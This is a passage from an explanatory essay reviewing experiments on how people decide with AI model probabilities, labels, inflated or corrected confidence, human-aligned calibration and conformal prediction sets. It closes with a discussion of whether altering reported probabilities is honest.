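Blackwell's theorem implies that a reader who uses both perfectly will do at least as well on average with a score as with a label derived from it. The theorem doesn't cover readers who make mistakes with the score, and they may make fewer with the label.

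Suppose a reader with B = 2 should read any proposal with more than a 50% chance of being valuable. The reader has a hunch that any given proposal has a 35% chance. The reader should ignore the hunch because it has nothing to do with the particular proposal, but instead averages it with the adviser's number.

| What the adviser reports | Average with the hunch | What the reader does |
|---|---|---|
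| 0.90 | 0.625 | Reads |
| 0.60 | 0.475 | Skips, wrongly |
| "Valuable", right 67.5% of the time | 0.513 | Reads |

With the scores, this reader reads only the 50 proposals at 0.90 and gains 40. With the label, the reader reads all 200 proposals labeled "valuable" and gains 70, the most that anyone with this threshold can gain. The label combines the proposals that the reader would misjudge with others that the reader judges correctly. This raises the first group's number just enough for the reader to act correctly on it, and the reader still acts correctly on the second group.

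The same label can also do harm. A reader whose hunch is 25% would average it with 0.675, get 0.46, and read nothing. With the scores, that reader would read the 50 proposals scored 0.90 and gain 40. In this example, the label helps a reader whose hunch is between 32.5% and 40%, hurts one whose hunch is between 10% and 32.5%, and makes no difference to one whose hunch is between 40% and 80%.

An adviser who knew about the 25% hunch could still find a label that beat the scores, but it would have to mark fewer proposals as "valuable" so that the label was stronger evidence. If the adviser marked the 50 proposals at 0.90 and 49 of those at 0.60, about 75% of them would be valuable. The reader would read all 99 and gain about 50.

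Dreyfuss and Hoong prove a general version of this. If the adviser knows what the reader already thinks about a case, and the reader's mistakes with the full score lead to wrong decisions, then some yes-or-no signal always does better than the score. The proof holds for any kind of mistake, provided that a higher score never makes the reader less inclined to act and that the reader treats a category as some kind of average of the scores inside it.

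An adviser rarely knows what each reader thinks of each case. Dreyfuss and Hoong argue that the best single cutoff is then close to the threshold that someone with only the model's score should use, which was 50% for the loans. Their argument applies only if a small change in the cutoff barely affects who follows the signal, and if the people who follow it have formed much the same impressions of the cases as everyone else.

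Braghieri (2026), in *Paternalistic Information Design*, shows that categories can undo a reader's bias completely only if they are both "safe", meaning that the biased reader acts correctly on each one, and "lossless", meaning that they keep all the value the score would have for an unbiased reader. The label passes both tests for the reader with the 35% hunch, but no set of categories can do so for the reader with the 25% hunch. That reader acts only on categories with at least a 75% chance, and the 200 proposals worth reading average 67.5%, so some always go unread. Braghieri also shows that biased reading is hardest to correct in decisions where information is most valuable.

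The loan specialists behaved much like these readers. Dreyfuss and Hoong had them give a final estimate of the chance of repayment and, in most cases, an initial estimate before they saw the model's signal. Most specialists understood the threshold, since they approved loans when their final estimate was above 50% and denied them when it was below. But they gave their initial estimate too much weight. With the 50% label, they tended to follow the model when their initial estimate was between about 40% and 90%.

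### What the loan result depends on

Everyone in the experiment had the same threshold, because the bonuses made the two errors equally bad. Real lenders lose far more on a default than they earn on a repaid loan. The bank in the earlier example needed at least a 90% chance of repayment, so a label with a 50% cutoff wouldn't be enough for it to decide which loans to approve.

In the experiment, the position of the cut mattered a lot. Labels cut at 30% or 70% did no better than no signal, and the 70% label was about 3 points worse than the probability. An adviser who doesn't know the reader's threshold therefore risks more by choosing a cut than by reporting the probability. When the specialists said at the end where they would want the cut, many picked a figure above 50%. Dreyfuss and Hoong think this is because loan staff are trained to look for clearly good applicants.

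The model had also used every detail the specialists could see, and their own impressions didn't help predict repayment once the model's probability was known. Any signal that made them follow the model more closely was therefore bound to improve their decisions. But a loan officer who has interviewed the applicant may have information the model didn't use, and a label that persuades such an officer to defer to the model could make decisions worse. Dreyfuss and Hoong say they are running further experiments on this.

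Dreyfuss and Hoong say that lenders have legal reasons not to let the model decide alone, even if people have nothing to add, since lenders may have to explain and defend a refusal to a court or a regulator. Many of the people involved already work with categories. The automated systems of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the two companies that buy many American mortgages from lenders, return verdicts such as "Approve/Eligible" or "Refer".

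The best label may also differ between people with the same threshold, because they make different mistakes. Dreyfuss and Hoong fitted a statistical model to each specialist's decisions and estimated that 55% would do best with the cutoff at 50%, 30% with it at 70% and 15% with it at 30%. They predict that giving each person the best of the three would add another 2.5 points, but the prediction is based on ten decisions per person under each condition, and nobody has tested it.

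When specialists could choose their help for two further decisions, 69 chose the probability, 45 chose a yes-or-no label, and 35 chose no help. About half of those who had done best with one of the labels still chose the probability.

### How fact-checkers used a probability

Fact-checkers can often find out things that a model doesn't know. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (2025; latest version August 2026), Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky had 3,501 members of the American public judge whether statements were true or false. The statements came from FEVEROUS, a database built from Wikipedia, and 65.4% of those in the study were true. Participants could search the web. They earned 35 cents for each correct answer, and more accurate probability estimates raised their chance of winning a $20 prize.

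The adviser was OpenAI's GPT-4o, a leading model in mid-2024, without internet access. Agarwal and colleagues took the probabilities it assigned to "true" and "false" as its next word and calibrated them against the known answers.

The paper's method relies on a curve, V(x), which is the chance that a person classifies a statement correctly after learning that its probability of being true is x. The first group of 1,501 people each judged 30 statements and saw the score for every one, which gave enough data to estimate the curve. People were right about 73% of the time at a score of 0.24, 62% at 0.50, 64% at 0.57 and 79% at 0.81.

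Suppose an adviser has equal numbers of statements scored 0.24 and 0.81. With the exact scores, people would be right (73% + 79%)/2 = 76% of the time. If the adviser merged the two groups and reported the average score, 0.525, people would be right about 63% of the time. Merging lowers accuracy here because the curve of accuracy against score lies below the straight line between the two points.

A curve is convex if it never rises above the straight line between any two of its points. If V is convex, merging scores can't raise accuracy, so an adviser who leaves the decision to people should show them the full score. An ideal reader with no other information has a convex V, because they are right with probability x when x is above 0.5 and 1 − x when it is below.

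The reader with the 35% hunch has a differently shaped curve. This reader skips proposals scored 0.60 and is right on about 40% of them, and reads proposals scored 0.90 and is right on about 90% of them, which averages 52.5% across the 200 proposals. At the merged score of 0.675, the reader is right 67.5% of the time. That is well above the straight line between the two original points, so merging helps. Agarwal and colleagues found no such bulge in the fact-checkers' curve, and their statistical test did not reject convexity.

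The method assumes that people's accuracy depends only on the number they see. Suppose the model is sure that half the statements in a group are true and sure that the other half are false, but all of them are reported at their average, 0.50. The method assumes that people find these statements as hard as ones reported at 0.50 because the model is unsure about them. This assumption is unlikely to be exactly right, because statements that are easy for a model tend to be easy for people too. Agarwal and colleagues checked how much the error mattered by using the curve to predict how well people would do under arrangements that the first group had never seen.

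### Five ways to share the work

A second group of 2,000 people then judged 40 statements each, eight under each of five arrangements. In two of the arrangements, the model decided the cases it was confident about and people decided the rest. In the other three, people decided every case.

| Who decides | What people see | Predicted accuracy | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model if score is below 0.33 or above 0.69, otherwise people | The score | 75.1% | 74.9% |
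| Model if score is below about 0.40 or above about 0.68, otherwise people | Only that 57% of their cases are true | 74.8% | 74.7% |
| People | The score | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| People | One of three numbers: 24%, 57% or 81% | 73.2% | 72.5% |
| People | Only that 65% of all cases are true | 67.3% | 68.9% |

Among the arrangements that left every decision to people, the full score was predicted to do best, by 0.3 points. In the test, the three-number display did better than the full score by 0.2 points. Neither gap means much, because the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 1.4 points or more. The results show that fact-checkers did as well, or nearly as well, with the three-number display as with the full score. Both displays were clearly better than giving people no information about the individual statement.

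Three numbers were enough because the curve V is close to three straight pieces, falling at low scores, almost flat in the middle and rising at high scores. Merging two scores on the same piece loses no accuracy, because the average of the two accuracies lies on the line. Agarwal and colleagues therefore cut the scale at 0.40 and 0.68, roughly where the pieces meet, and reported the average score in each grade.

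The three grades were still probabilities, so the display was closer to the funder's three grades with numbers attached, described earlier, than to a verdict of "true" or "false". Agarwal and colleagues did not test a signal with only two categories.

Letting the model decide the cases it was confident about and showing people its scores for the rest worked better than any display alone. This method, which is the funder's earlier scheme with two cut-offs, was right 74.9% of the time, 2.6 points more than when people saw every score. It also cut the time people spent per statement from about 45 seconds to about 20. The model alone was right 73.3% of the time, so involving people did improve accuracy.

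People improved accuracy on the uncertain statements. At a score of 0.50, where the model can only guess, they were right 62% of the time. Below 0.33 and above 0.69, they did worse than if they had copied the model's answer. Once the model handled those cases, hiding the scores for the rest reduced accuracy by only 0.2 points, which is not significant. The effect was small because the curve is almost flat in that range.

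Scores also affected how hard people worked. People spent about 40% less time on a statement when the model was certain than when its score was 0.50. But overall, showing the scores reduced time and web searches by only about a tenth, and Agarwal and colleagues estimate that the loss of effort did little damage to people's own judgments. Lost effort can matter more in other jobs. They cite a field experiment by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua in which recruiters made better decisions with a less precise model, because the more precise one led them to stop paying attention. In a job like that, a coarser signal might help by keeping people alert.

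The predictions were furthest off for people who saw only the 65% base rate. They were right 68.9% of the time, not the predicted 67.3%, probably because the statements that were easy for the model were also a little easier for people. The other four predictions were within 1.2 points.

### Why the two experiments differ

Agarwal and colleagues used their own data to explore why their results differed from the loan study's. They asked which display would make people most likely to give the model's answer, whether or not it was right. The curve for this goal isn't convex, and the best display for it is a yes-or-no signal with a cutoff of about 0.52, which is close to the label that worked for the loan specialists.

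The specialists had no information that the model lacked, so agreeing with it was almost the same goal as being right. The fact-checkers could look things up, and on uncertain statements they were right more often than the model. A signal that made them agree with it on those statements would have removed that advantage. Both groups gave the model's score too little influence when the model was confident, but the amount of harm this did differed between the two studies.

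The loan specialists were professionals who saw a yes or a no next to the application, while the fact-checkers were members of the public who always saw a number. No experiment has given both groups the same choice of displays, so some of the difference in results may have come from the people or the wording. Dreyfuss and Hoong point out that the methods also differed. The approach based on V(x) assumes that accuracy depends only on the number shown, and this assumption does not hold when the person and the model rely on the same information, as they did for the loans.

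The case for a yes-or-no label is weaker when the funder's expert knows the applicants or the field, because that expert, like a fact-checker with a web browser, can draw on information outside the summary. The case is stronger for a junior staff member who reads only the summary given to the model.

The loan experiment may become more typical as models improve. Agarwal and colleagues used the same curve to estimate what would happen on 5,000 of the statements if they replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model of mid-2026, with access to the web. Sol alone was right 86.4% of the time. People who saw Sol's scores and made every decision would be right less often, 83.0% of the time. The best division of work would pass 13.9% of the statements to people and leave the rest to Sol. It would be right 86.7% of the time, only 0.3 points better than Sol alone. The estimate assumes that people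 react to a given score in the same way whichever model it comes from.

People now have very little to add on this task, and some of Sol's remaining errors were not errors. Agarwal and colleagues checked 20 cases where Sol disagreed with the database and found that the database's answer was wrong or ambiguous in 12.

### Radiologists and the model's second opinion

Unlike those two studies, an earlier one by Agarwal and Moehring, with Pranav Rajpurkar and Tobias Salz, involved experts with valuable information of their own. In *Combining human expertise with artificial intelligence* (2023), they asked professional radiologists to assess X-rays with and without a model's predictions, and with and without the patient's clinical history, which the model did not use.

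Clinical history improved the radiologists' assessments. The model's predictions did not do so consistently, and for some cases the radiologists were more accurate without the predictions. Under the approach based on V(x), the full score was therefore not the best display for those cases, though the experiment did not test a label or a set of grades. The researchers concluded that, unless radiologists could learn to use the predictions properly, a hospital should usually give each case either to the model or to a radiologist working alone.

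The radiologists and the fact-checkers made different mistakes. Agarwal and colleagues describe both with a formula that raises the model's odds and the odds from the person's own evidence to separate powers, then multiplies the results to get the person's final odds. If the two sources were independent, the ideal power for each would be 1. The radiologists' powers were 0.26 for the model and 0.87 for their own evidence, while the fact-checkers' were 0.8 and 1.6.

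If the model's probability is 90% and the person's own evidence is evenly balanced, the radiologists' formula gives 64% and the fact-checkers' gives 85%. If the model's probability is 50% and the person's own evidence points to 80%, the formulas give 77% and 90% respectively. The radiologists gave their own evidence about the right weight and mostly ignored the model, while the fact-checkers took the model into account but gave their own evidence far too much weight. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that professionals may know their own abilities but distrust outside advice.

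Either mistake gives the model too little influence on the final decision, and a label could in principle correct either. But the radiologists knew things that the model did not, so a label strong enough to make them follow the model would sometimes have led them to abandon a correct judgment. They also counted the same evidence twice, because they did not allow for the fact that they and the model were looking at the same X-ray, which makes their agreement weaker confirmation than it seems.

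### Bail decisions in Dane County

The evidence from outside the laboratory comes from a court in Dane County, Wisconsin, where researchers ran a randomised trial of the Public Safety Assessment, a tool that estimates risk from a defendant's age and criminal record. It grades the risk of a missed court date and the risk of a new arrest, each from 1 to 6, and flags defendants with a higher risk of violent crime. The grades come with a recommendation about release. The judge saw the tool's report in randomly selected cases and made the decision in every case.

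Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) analysed the trial in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* They counted a decision to require cash bail as correct if, without it, the defendant would have done something bail is meant to prevent, such as missing a court date. Seeing the report did not make judges' decisions more accurate, and replacing the judges with the algorithm would have made the decisions less accurate.

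The trial can't show whether judges would have done better with probabilities, because every report gave coarse grades and a recommendation instead. It does show that adding a recommendation to a score isn't enough to improve experts' decisions. Unlike the loan specialists, judges could see more than the tool used and did better than it could alone, so a clearer signal that made them follow the tool more often might well have made their decisions worse.

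## How people read a probability and whether to adjust it for them

The loan experiment dealt with misread probabilities by replacing them with a yes or no. An adviser could instead adjust the probability so that people who misread it will act correctly. Researchers have tried this, and whether it worked depends on what they counted as an improvement.

### The weight people give a chance

People tend to treat small chances as larger than they are and large chances as smaller. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky included this in prospect theory, their account of how people choose between gambles. A standard version gives a probability p the weight

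w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

The number γ (gamma) sets the strength of the distortion, and at γ = 1 there is none. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* uses γ = 0.71, an estimate for Americans from an international survey. For a score of 0.90, p^γ is 0.928 and (1 − p)^γ is 0.195. Raising their sum, 1.123, to the power 1/0.71 gives 1.177, so the weight is 0.928/1.177, or about 0.79.

The paper proposes running the formula backwards. If people treat 0.97 as 0.90, the adviser should show 0.97 when the true probability is 0.90. For the four scores of the invented model, the exact answers are:

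| True probability | Weight people give it | Number to show instead |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.016 |
| 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.135 |
| 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.70 |
| 0.90 | 0.79 | 0.97 |

The formula has no simple inverse, so the paper uses an approximation that is off by about one percentage point on average. It is less accurate near the top of the scale, where it turns 0.90 into 0.998 and 0.95 into slightly more than 1.

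Misreading a score, like miscalibration, matters only if it moves the score across the reader's threshold. The readers with B = 2 and B = 8 would make the same choices with the weights as with the true probabilities. The reader with B = 1.25 would treat 0.90 as 0.79, just under the threshold of 0.8, and miss a gain of 6.25. A reader with B = 10 would treat 0.05 as 0.11, just over the threshold of 0.1, and lose 250 by reading the 500 worst proposals.

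The road-salting students described earlier salted too rarely, whereas the weighting curve predicts that they would salt too often. The right threshold for salting was about 17%, and the curve gives a 10% chance about that much weight. Correcting only for the curve, by showing them 13.5% instead of 20%, would have made their mistake worse. Other parts of prospect theory may explain their behaviour.

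### Corrected numbers for rain and loans

*Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* tested the correction on American online workers. In the rain task, 150 people imagined planning an outdoor activity, saw a chance of rain, and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to cancel. In the loan task, 175 people rated how likely they were to approve a loan, saw the model's probability of repayment, and could then change their rating. Everyone judged 20 cases and learned the outcome of each.

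The researchers compared five displays, with 30 people per display for rain and 35 for loans. The first showed a neural network's raw score, and the second showed the score after calibration. The third showed the raw score with the prospect theory correction, and the fourth showed the calibrated score with the same correction. The fifth showed the same kind of numbers as the fourth, but the researchers picked the outcomes at random.

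In both tasks, people's ratings followed the model most closely when the score was both calibrated and corrected. The difference from every other display was significant, except for the corrected raw score in the loan task. Calibration alone made almost no difference to people's ratings, although it cut the average calibration error from 8.9 percentage points to 0.8 for rain and from 6.4 to 0.6 for loans. The correction changed people's ratings, but their stated trust in the model, on a scale from 1 to 7, did not differ significantly among the four real displays.

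People can agree more closely with a model without making better decisions. The rain task could not show whether decisions improved, because it had no right answers without a statement of how bad it would be to cancel on a dry day or to get wet.

In the loan task, a rating of 5 earned 10 cents if the borrower repaid and lost 10 cents if not, and a rating of 4 earned or lost 5 cents. Ratings of 1 and 2 were refusals, with the same stakes of 10 and 5 cents, but they earned money if the borrower defaulted and lost it if the borrower repaid. The best policy was therefore to choose 5 whenever repayment was more likely than not, and otherwise 1.

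If the model's probabilities were spread evenly from 0 to 1, someone who followed the best policy would earn 5 cents a loan on average, and their ratings would have a correlation of 0.87 with the model. Someone who spread their ratings in proportion to the probability would have a higher correlation, 0.98, but earn only 4 cents. The paper reports an average bonus of 31 cents for the whole group and does not compare earnings between displays.

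### Making the advice sound surer

An earlier experiment did measure whether people got the right answer. Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022), in *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, asked people to identify the period of a painting, the city in a photograph, sarcasm in an online comment, or a person's income level from census details. Each participant answered 32 two-choice questions and could revise their answers after seeing advice with a confidence level. The "AI" advice was really the average answer of earlier participants.

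One study found that people changed their answers about half the time when given advice. It fitted a model of how they responded, then searched for the change in the advice's stated confidence that would most improve their final answers. The best change made the stated confidence much higher, especially when it had been close to 50%, but never changed which answer the advice recommended.

When 50 new American participants per task saw the inflated confidence, accuracy rose on nearly all the tasks. British participants who saw inflated confidence were right 8.5 percentage points more often on paintings and 1.7 points more often on cities than those who saw the original advice. The gain was statistically significant when the researchers pooled the two countries.

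The gains were largest where the adviser was much better than the people. Its advice on paintings was right 90% of the time, and people on their own were right 64% of the time, so almost anything that made them follow it would have helped. The loan specialists' yes-or-no label probably worked for the same reason. Vodrahalli and colleagues did not test experts, and they note that the advice was generally better than the judgment of the people receiving it.

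Their measure also weights both kinds of error equally. The funder's reader with B = 1.25, who needs to be 80% sure, lost money with overconfident scores. Inflated confidence would help someone with a threshold near 50% who defers too little, but could harm someone who needs to be nearly certain.

### A cautious score as a teacher

Scores can also affect the judgements people later make on their own. *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* (2026), a preregistered experiment posted in November, taught 300 novices to judge whether images of white blood cells showed blasts, immature cells that can be a sign of cancer. Participants each gave a probability for 100 cells and learned the right answer after each one. They then judged another 100, seeing a model's prediction after each judgement. Finally, they judged new cells without help, and their chance of a $4 bonus depended on their Brier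 score.

Three groups of 100 people each saw predictions from the same model, which was right about 94% of the time. The first group saw the model's original probabilities, which were too close to 0.5 for a model that accurate. The second saw calibrated probabilities, which were below 0.1 or above 0.9 for more than 80% of the cells. The third saw only the label "blast" or "non-blast".

The researchers measured people's calibration with the reliability part of the Brier score, where 0 is perfect. The group that saw the cautious probabilities improved from 0.063 to 0.041. The other two groups started at about the same level and barely changed.

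Novices were very overconfident at first. According to the study's fitted curve, when people in the cautious group said 90%, the cell was a blast only about two-thirds of the time in the first phase and about 77% of the time in the final phase. A model that is right 94% of the time should often be 90% sure, but that much confidence is rarely justified for a novice who is right 70% of the time. The cautious scores showed novices a level of confidence closer to what their own skill justified.

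The cautious scores made people less certain overall but did not teach them which cells were difficult. All three groups classified about 3 to 4 percentage points more cells correctly by the end, with no clear difference between them. The researchers also corrected everyone's probabilities for general overconfidence and found that the corrected judgements had become only slightly more informative in Blackwell's sense, and no more so for people who had seen probabilities than for those who had seen only verdicts.

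The experiment tested novices on one task within a single session, and it did not measure decisions made with the score on screen. It doesn't contradict the earlier result with inflated confidence. When the adviser is better than they are, people who must decide now may do best with a score that makes them defer. A cautious score may teach more to people who will later work alone.

### Learning what an adviser's numbers mean

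An adviser might not need to adjust its probabilities if people can learn to do so themselves. Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, tested this with 200 people. On each of 50 trials, participants watched moving dots, saw an AI's answer and its confidence, and judged whether the AI was right. The colours of the dots were equally common, so people could learn only from the AI's confidence and the feedback.

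Every version of the AI adviser was right half the time. Its confidence separated right answers from wrong ones so well that an ideal observer would have scored 97%. However, the confidence level above which an answer was probably right differed: 50% for the standard adviser, 75% for the overconfident one and 25% for the underconfident one. A fourth adviser was more confident when it was wrong.

| Adviser | Correct, trials 1–10 | Correct, trials 41–50 |
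|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Overconfident | 55% | 87% |
| Underconfident | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 42% | 69% |

People learned within 50 trials to correct for an AI that was overconfident or underconfident, but 44% of those advised by an AI whose confidence was reversed never learned to interpret it correctly. The fitted model suggests that people started out too trusting, treating a stated confidence of 50% as if the AI were about 65% likely to be right.

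These conditions favoured learning because people saw the right answer immediately after every judgement. Li and Steyvers expect learning to be harder when feedback comes late or never. A research funder's staff would therefore probably have to rely on published calibration figures. Learning also limits what an adviser can gain by inflating its numbers. The people who saw inflated confidence in the earlier experiment never learned which answers were right, so they could not discover that the adviser overstated its confidence.

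### Confidence that separates right answers from wrong ones

People can learn to correct a shifted scale only if the adviser's confidence is related to whether it is right. Li and Steyvers (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, varied the strength of that relation. They asked 110 people which of four colours had the most dots. Participants gave an answer, saw an AI's answer and confidence, and could then change their own answer. Discrimination here is how well the AI's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones, rather than positive items from negative ones.

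| AI's accuracy | Discrimination of its confidence | People's accuracy before advice | After advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 66% | 0.50 | 57% | 67% |
| 66% | 0.76 | 55% | 69% |
| 66% | 0.89 | 53% | 73% |
| 66% | 0.99 | 53% | 78% |
| 55% | 0.99 | 57% | 78% |

When four advisers were equally accurate, people did better with advisers whose confidence better distinguished right answers from wrong ones. An adviser that was right only 55% of the time, but whose confidence made this distinction well, helped people more than any of the 66% accurate advisers whose confidence did so less well.

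Suppose a person is right 55% of the time, whether or not the AI is right, and the AI's confidence perfectly identifies its mistakes. The person can follow the AI when it is right and answer alone when it is wrong. With an AI that is right 66% of the time, joint accuracy is 66% + 55% × 34%, or about 85%. With an AI that is right 55% of the time, it is about 80%. Without informative confidence, the person can do no better than always follow the more accurate AI, which gives 66%.

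Each group had only 21 to 23 people, and few real models give confidence scores as extreme as 0.99. The result still suggests that a funder choosing between two models should compare their discrimination as well as the accuracy of their labels. It also shows that people with some skill of their own do worse when they see only a yes-or-no label, because they can't tell which labels to overrule.

### When the expert knows something the score does not

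Experts can sensibly overrule an adviser only if they have information it lacks, and that information complicates the case for calibration. In a post on the blog *Statistical Modeling*, the computer scientist Jessica Hullman notes that acting on a calibrated probability as though it were true is the best policy for someone who knows nothing else about the case. If experts knew nothing else, she adds, we could automate the decision.

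Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making*, proved that a perfectly calibrated score can leave an expert unable to make the best decisions, even if the expert uses it sensibly. Sensible use here means that a rise in the score or in the expert's own confidence never makes the expert less inclined to act.

Suppose an expert with B = 2 has met the applicants, and is keen on some of the proposals that the invented model scored 0.20 or 0.60:

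| Score | Expert is keen | Expert is not keen |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 30 of 75 valuable (40%) | 60 of 75 valuable (80%) |
| 0.20 | 45 of 75 valuable (60%) | 15 of 225 valuable (7%) |

The scores are still calibrated, since 90 of the 150 proposals at 0.60 and 60 of the 300 at 0.20 are valuable. The expert's enthusiasm is also informative, because half of the proposals the expert is keen on are valuable, compared with a quarter of the others. But among the proposals the expert is keen on, those scored 0.60 are less likely to be valuable than those scored 0.20. This might happen if the expert was reacting to the applicants' reputations, which the model had given too much weight in the 0.60 group and missed in the 0.20 group.

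The best plan is to read the two groups above 50%, for a gain of 15 + 45 = 60. A sensible expert can't follow this plan, because anyone who reads a proposal they like at 0.20 will also read one they like at 0.60, and reading that group loses 15. The most this expert can gain is 45.

The remedy is a property called human alignment, described in *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* (Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2026). If both the score and the expert's own confidence are at least as high in one group of cases as in another, the event must be at least as likely in the first group. The proposals in the table break this rule, because those with both a high score and high expert confidence are valuable only 40% of the time.

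A model can satisfy the rule if its scores are calibrated separately for each level of the expert's confidence, which is a form of multicalibration. In the example, the expert would first say whether they were keen, and the model would then show 0.40, 0.80, 0.60 or 0.07, according to the table. An expert with B = 2 who read everything above 0.5 would gain the full 60. The expert has to commit to an opinion before seeing the score, and the funder needs enough known outcomes for every combination of score and opinion.

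Alignment also makes it easier to learn from experience when to trust a score. Suppose an expert has five levels of confidence and the model uses 100 different scores. Without alignment, the expert may have to learn what to do for each of 500 combinations. With perfect alignment, the expert only has to learn five cut-offs on the score, one for each level of confidence.

### Alignment in a card game

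Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2025), in *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making*, tested the idea with 703 people. Players saw 21 cards from a pile of 65 and guessed the colour of a card drawn from the pile. They then saw an AI's probability that the card was red and could change their guess. The AI was perfectly calibrated in every version, but the researchers controlled which cards players saw. In the worst-aligned version, those cards tended to include too few reds when the AI's probability was too low for that pile, and too many when it was too high.

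The better-aligned versions helped players whose first guess was wrong. These players moved to the best guess at least 15 percentage points more often than similar players in the worst-aligned version.

A real adviser can't choose what its users see, but it can change its scores, so Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez used data from 302 other players to recalibrate the AI for the worst-aligned version. This cut the largest violation of alignment from 0.20 to 0.12, but players chose the best colour only about 2 percentage points more often. The evidence for that gain was strong when the player's first guess had been right and weak when it had been wrong. They expect more data and finer adjustments to help more, but so far the experiment gives clearer evidence that poor alignment does harm than that an adviser can fix it.

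### Lists of possible answers

An adviser can also express uncertainty by listing every plausible answer. *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that guarantees how often the list contains the right answer, provided that new cases resemble old ones.

Suppose the funder wants its lists to include the correct verdict at least 90% of the time. For past proposals, it looks up the probability the model gave the correct verdict. In the invented model, that probability was at least 0.60 for 850 of the 1,000 proposals and at least 0.40 for 910. The funder therefore lists every verdict with a probability of at least 0.40. Proposals with a 0.90 probability of being valuable get "valuable", those at 0.60 get "valuable or not valuable", and those at 0.20 and 0.05 get "not valuable".

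For a yes-or-no event, a prediction set therefore sorts scores into three grades. These are the same grades as in the earlier example that merged 0.05 and 0.20, so they help the reader with B = 1.25 but not the reader with B = 8.

The guarantee is also an average over all cases. Here the list contains the right verdict for 91% of all proposals but for only 61% of the valuable ones (135 of 220). The 91% could easily mislead a funder worried about missing good proposals.

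How much a list helps depends on what the reader does with it. *Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification* (2025) considers two extreme readers, an expert who always recognises the right answer when the list contains it and a guesser who picks from the list at random. With the funder's lists, the expert would be right on about 91% of the proposals and the guesser on about 83.5%, slightly worse than the 85% from following the original label. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) argues more generally that there is no single best way to use a prediction set, whereas someone who has a calibrated probability and knows how bad each kind of mistake would be can work out what to do.

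Lists make more sense when there are many possible answers, as in medical diagnosis. Cresswell and colleagues asked people to name objects in awkward photographs, the emotion in online comments, or the type of thing that a name in a sentence refers to, choosing from 10 or 20 possible answers. Some people got no help, some got the model's three most likely answers, and some got lists that were longer when the model was less sure, averaging 1.7 to 2.5 answers. Both kinds of list were about equally likely to contain the right answer, but people were significantly more accurate with the varying lists than with the fixed ones in all three tasks, so the length of the list gave them useful information about the model's uncertainty. The researchers deliberately didn't show people the model's probabilities, so we can't tell from this trial whether people would have done better with those.

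Lists may also include answers that no expert would consider. *Validation of conformal prediction in cervical atypia classification* compared a model's lists for cervical cell images with sets of labels from several experts. The model's lists reliably contained the true class but often included unlikely ones too.

### Whether an altered number is honest

If people read 0.97 as 0.90, then when the calibrated probability is 0.90, showing them 0.97 gives them a more accurate belief than showing them 0.90. This is the best argument for altering the numbers, and it has some force, since the purpose of advice is to inform the person receiving it.

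But the correction uses the same curve for everybody. A reader with B = 6 who takes numbers at face value should read the proposals with a 20% chance, but the corrected display shows them as 13.5%, below the reader's threshold of about 17%. The reader therefore skips 300 proposals and misses a gain of 60. Advisers rarely know which readers misjudge probabilities, and the corrected number is false for those who don't.

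An altered score is also wrong for every purpose other than the decision it was designed for. Anyone adding up the altered scores would expect about 154 valuable proposals among the top 200 instead of 135. Hullman points out that doctors and others may have to justify individual decisions to a court or an employer. A doctor who had acted on an inflated score would have to defend that decision with a probability that nobody believed.

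The researchers who tested these methods share some of these worries. Vodrahalli and colleagues agree that showing users altered confidence can mislead them, and say their method isn't suitable for practical use yet. *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* says its results don't justify secretly misreporting a model's uncertainty. It recommends keeping the calibrated probability available and treating any signal designed for teaching as a separate, openly described product.

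Some adjustments can be made for readers without misleading them. A yes-or-no label hides detail without misrepresenting the odds, provided the reader knows the threshold. Human-aligned scores depend on the person using them, but each score still matches how often the event happens among cases with that score and that level of confidence from the person. Another option is to train the reader. The two-minute explanation of overconfidence described earlier improved security officials' probability judgements without anyone having to change a number.

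Telling people that the numbers have been altered might also make the alteration less effective. Someone who knows that an adviser shows 0.97 in place of 0.90 can convert it back, and people in the dots experiment learned to make a similar correction from feedback alone. To show that a disclosed adjustment still works, researchers would need to tell participants about it and then measure the quality of their decisions, having stated in advance how much each kind of error counts.
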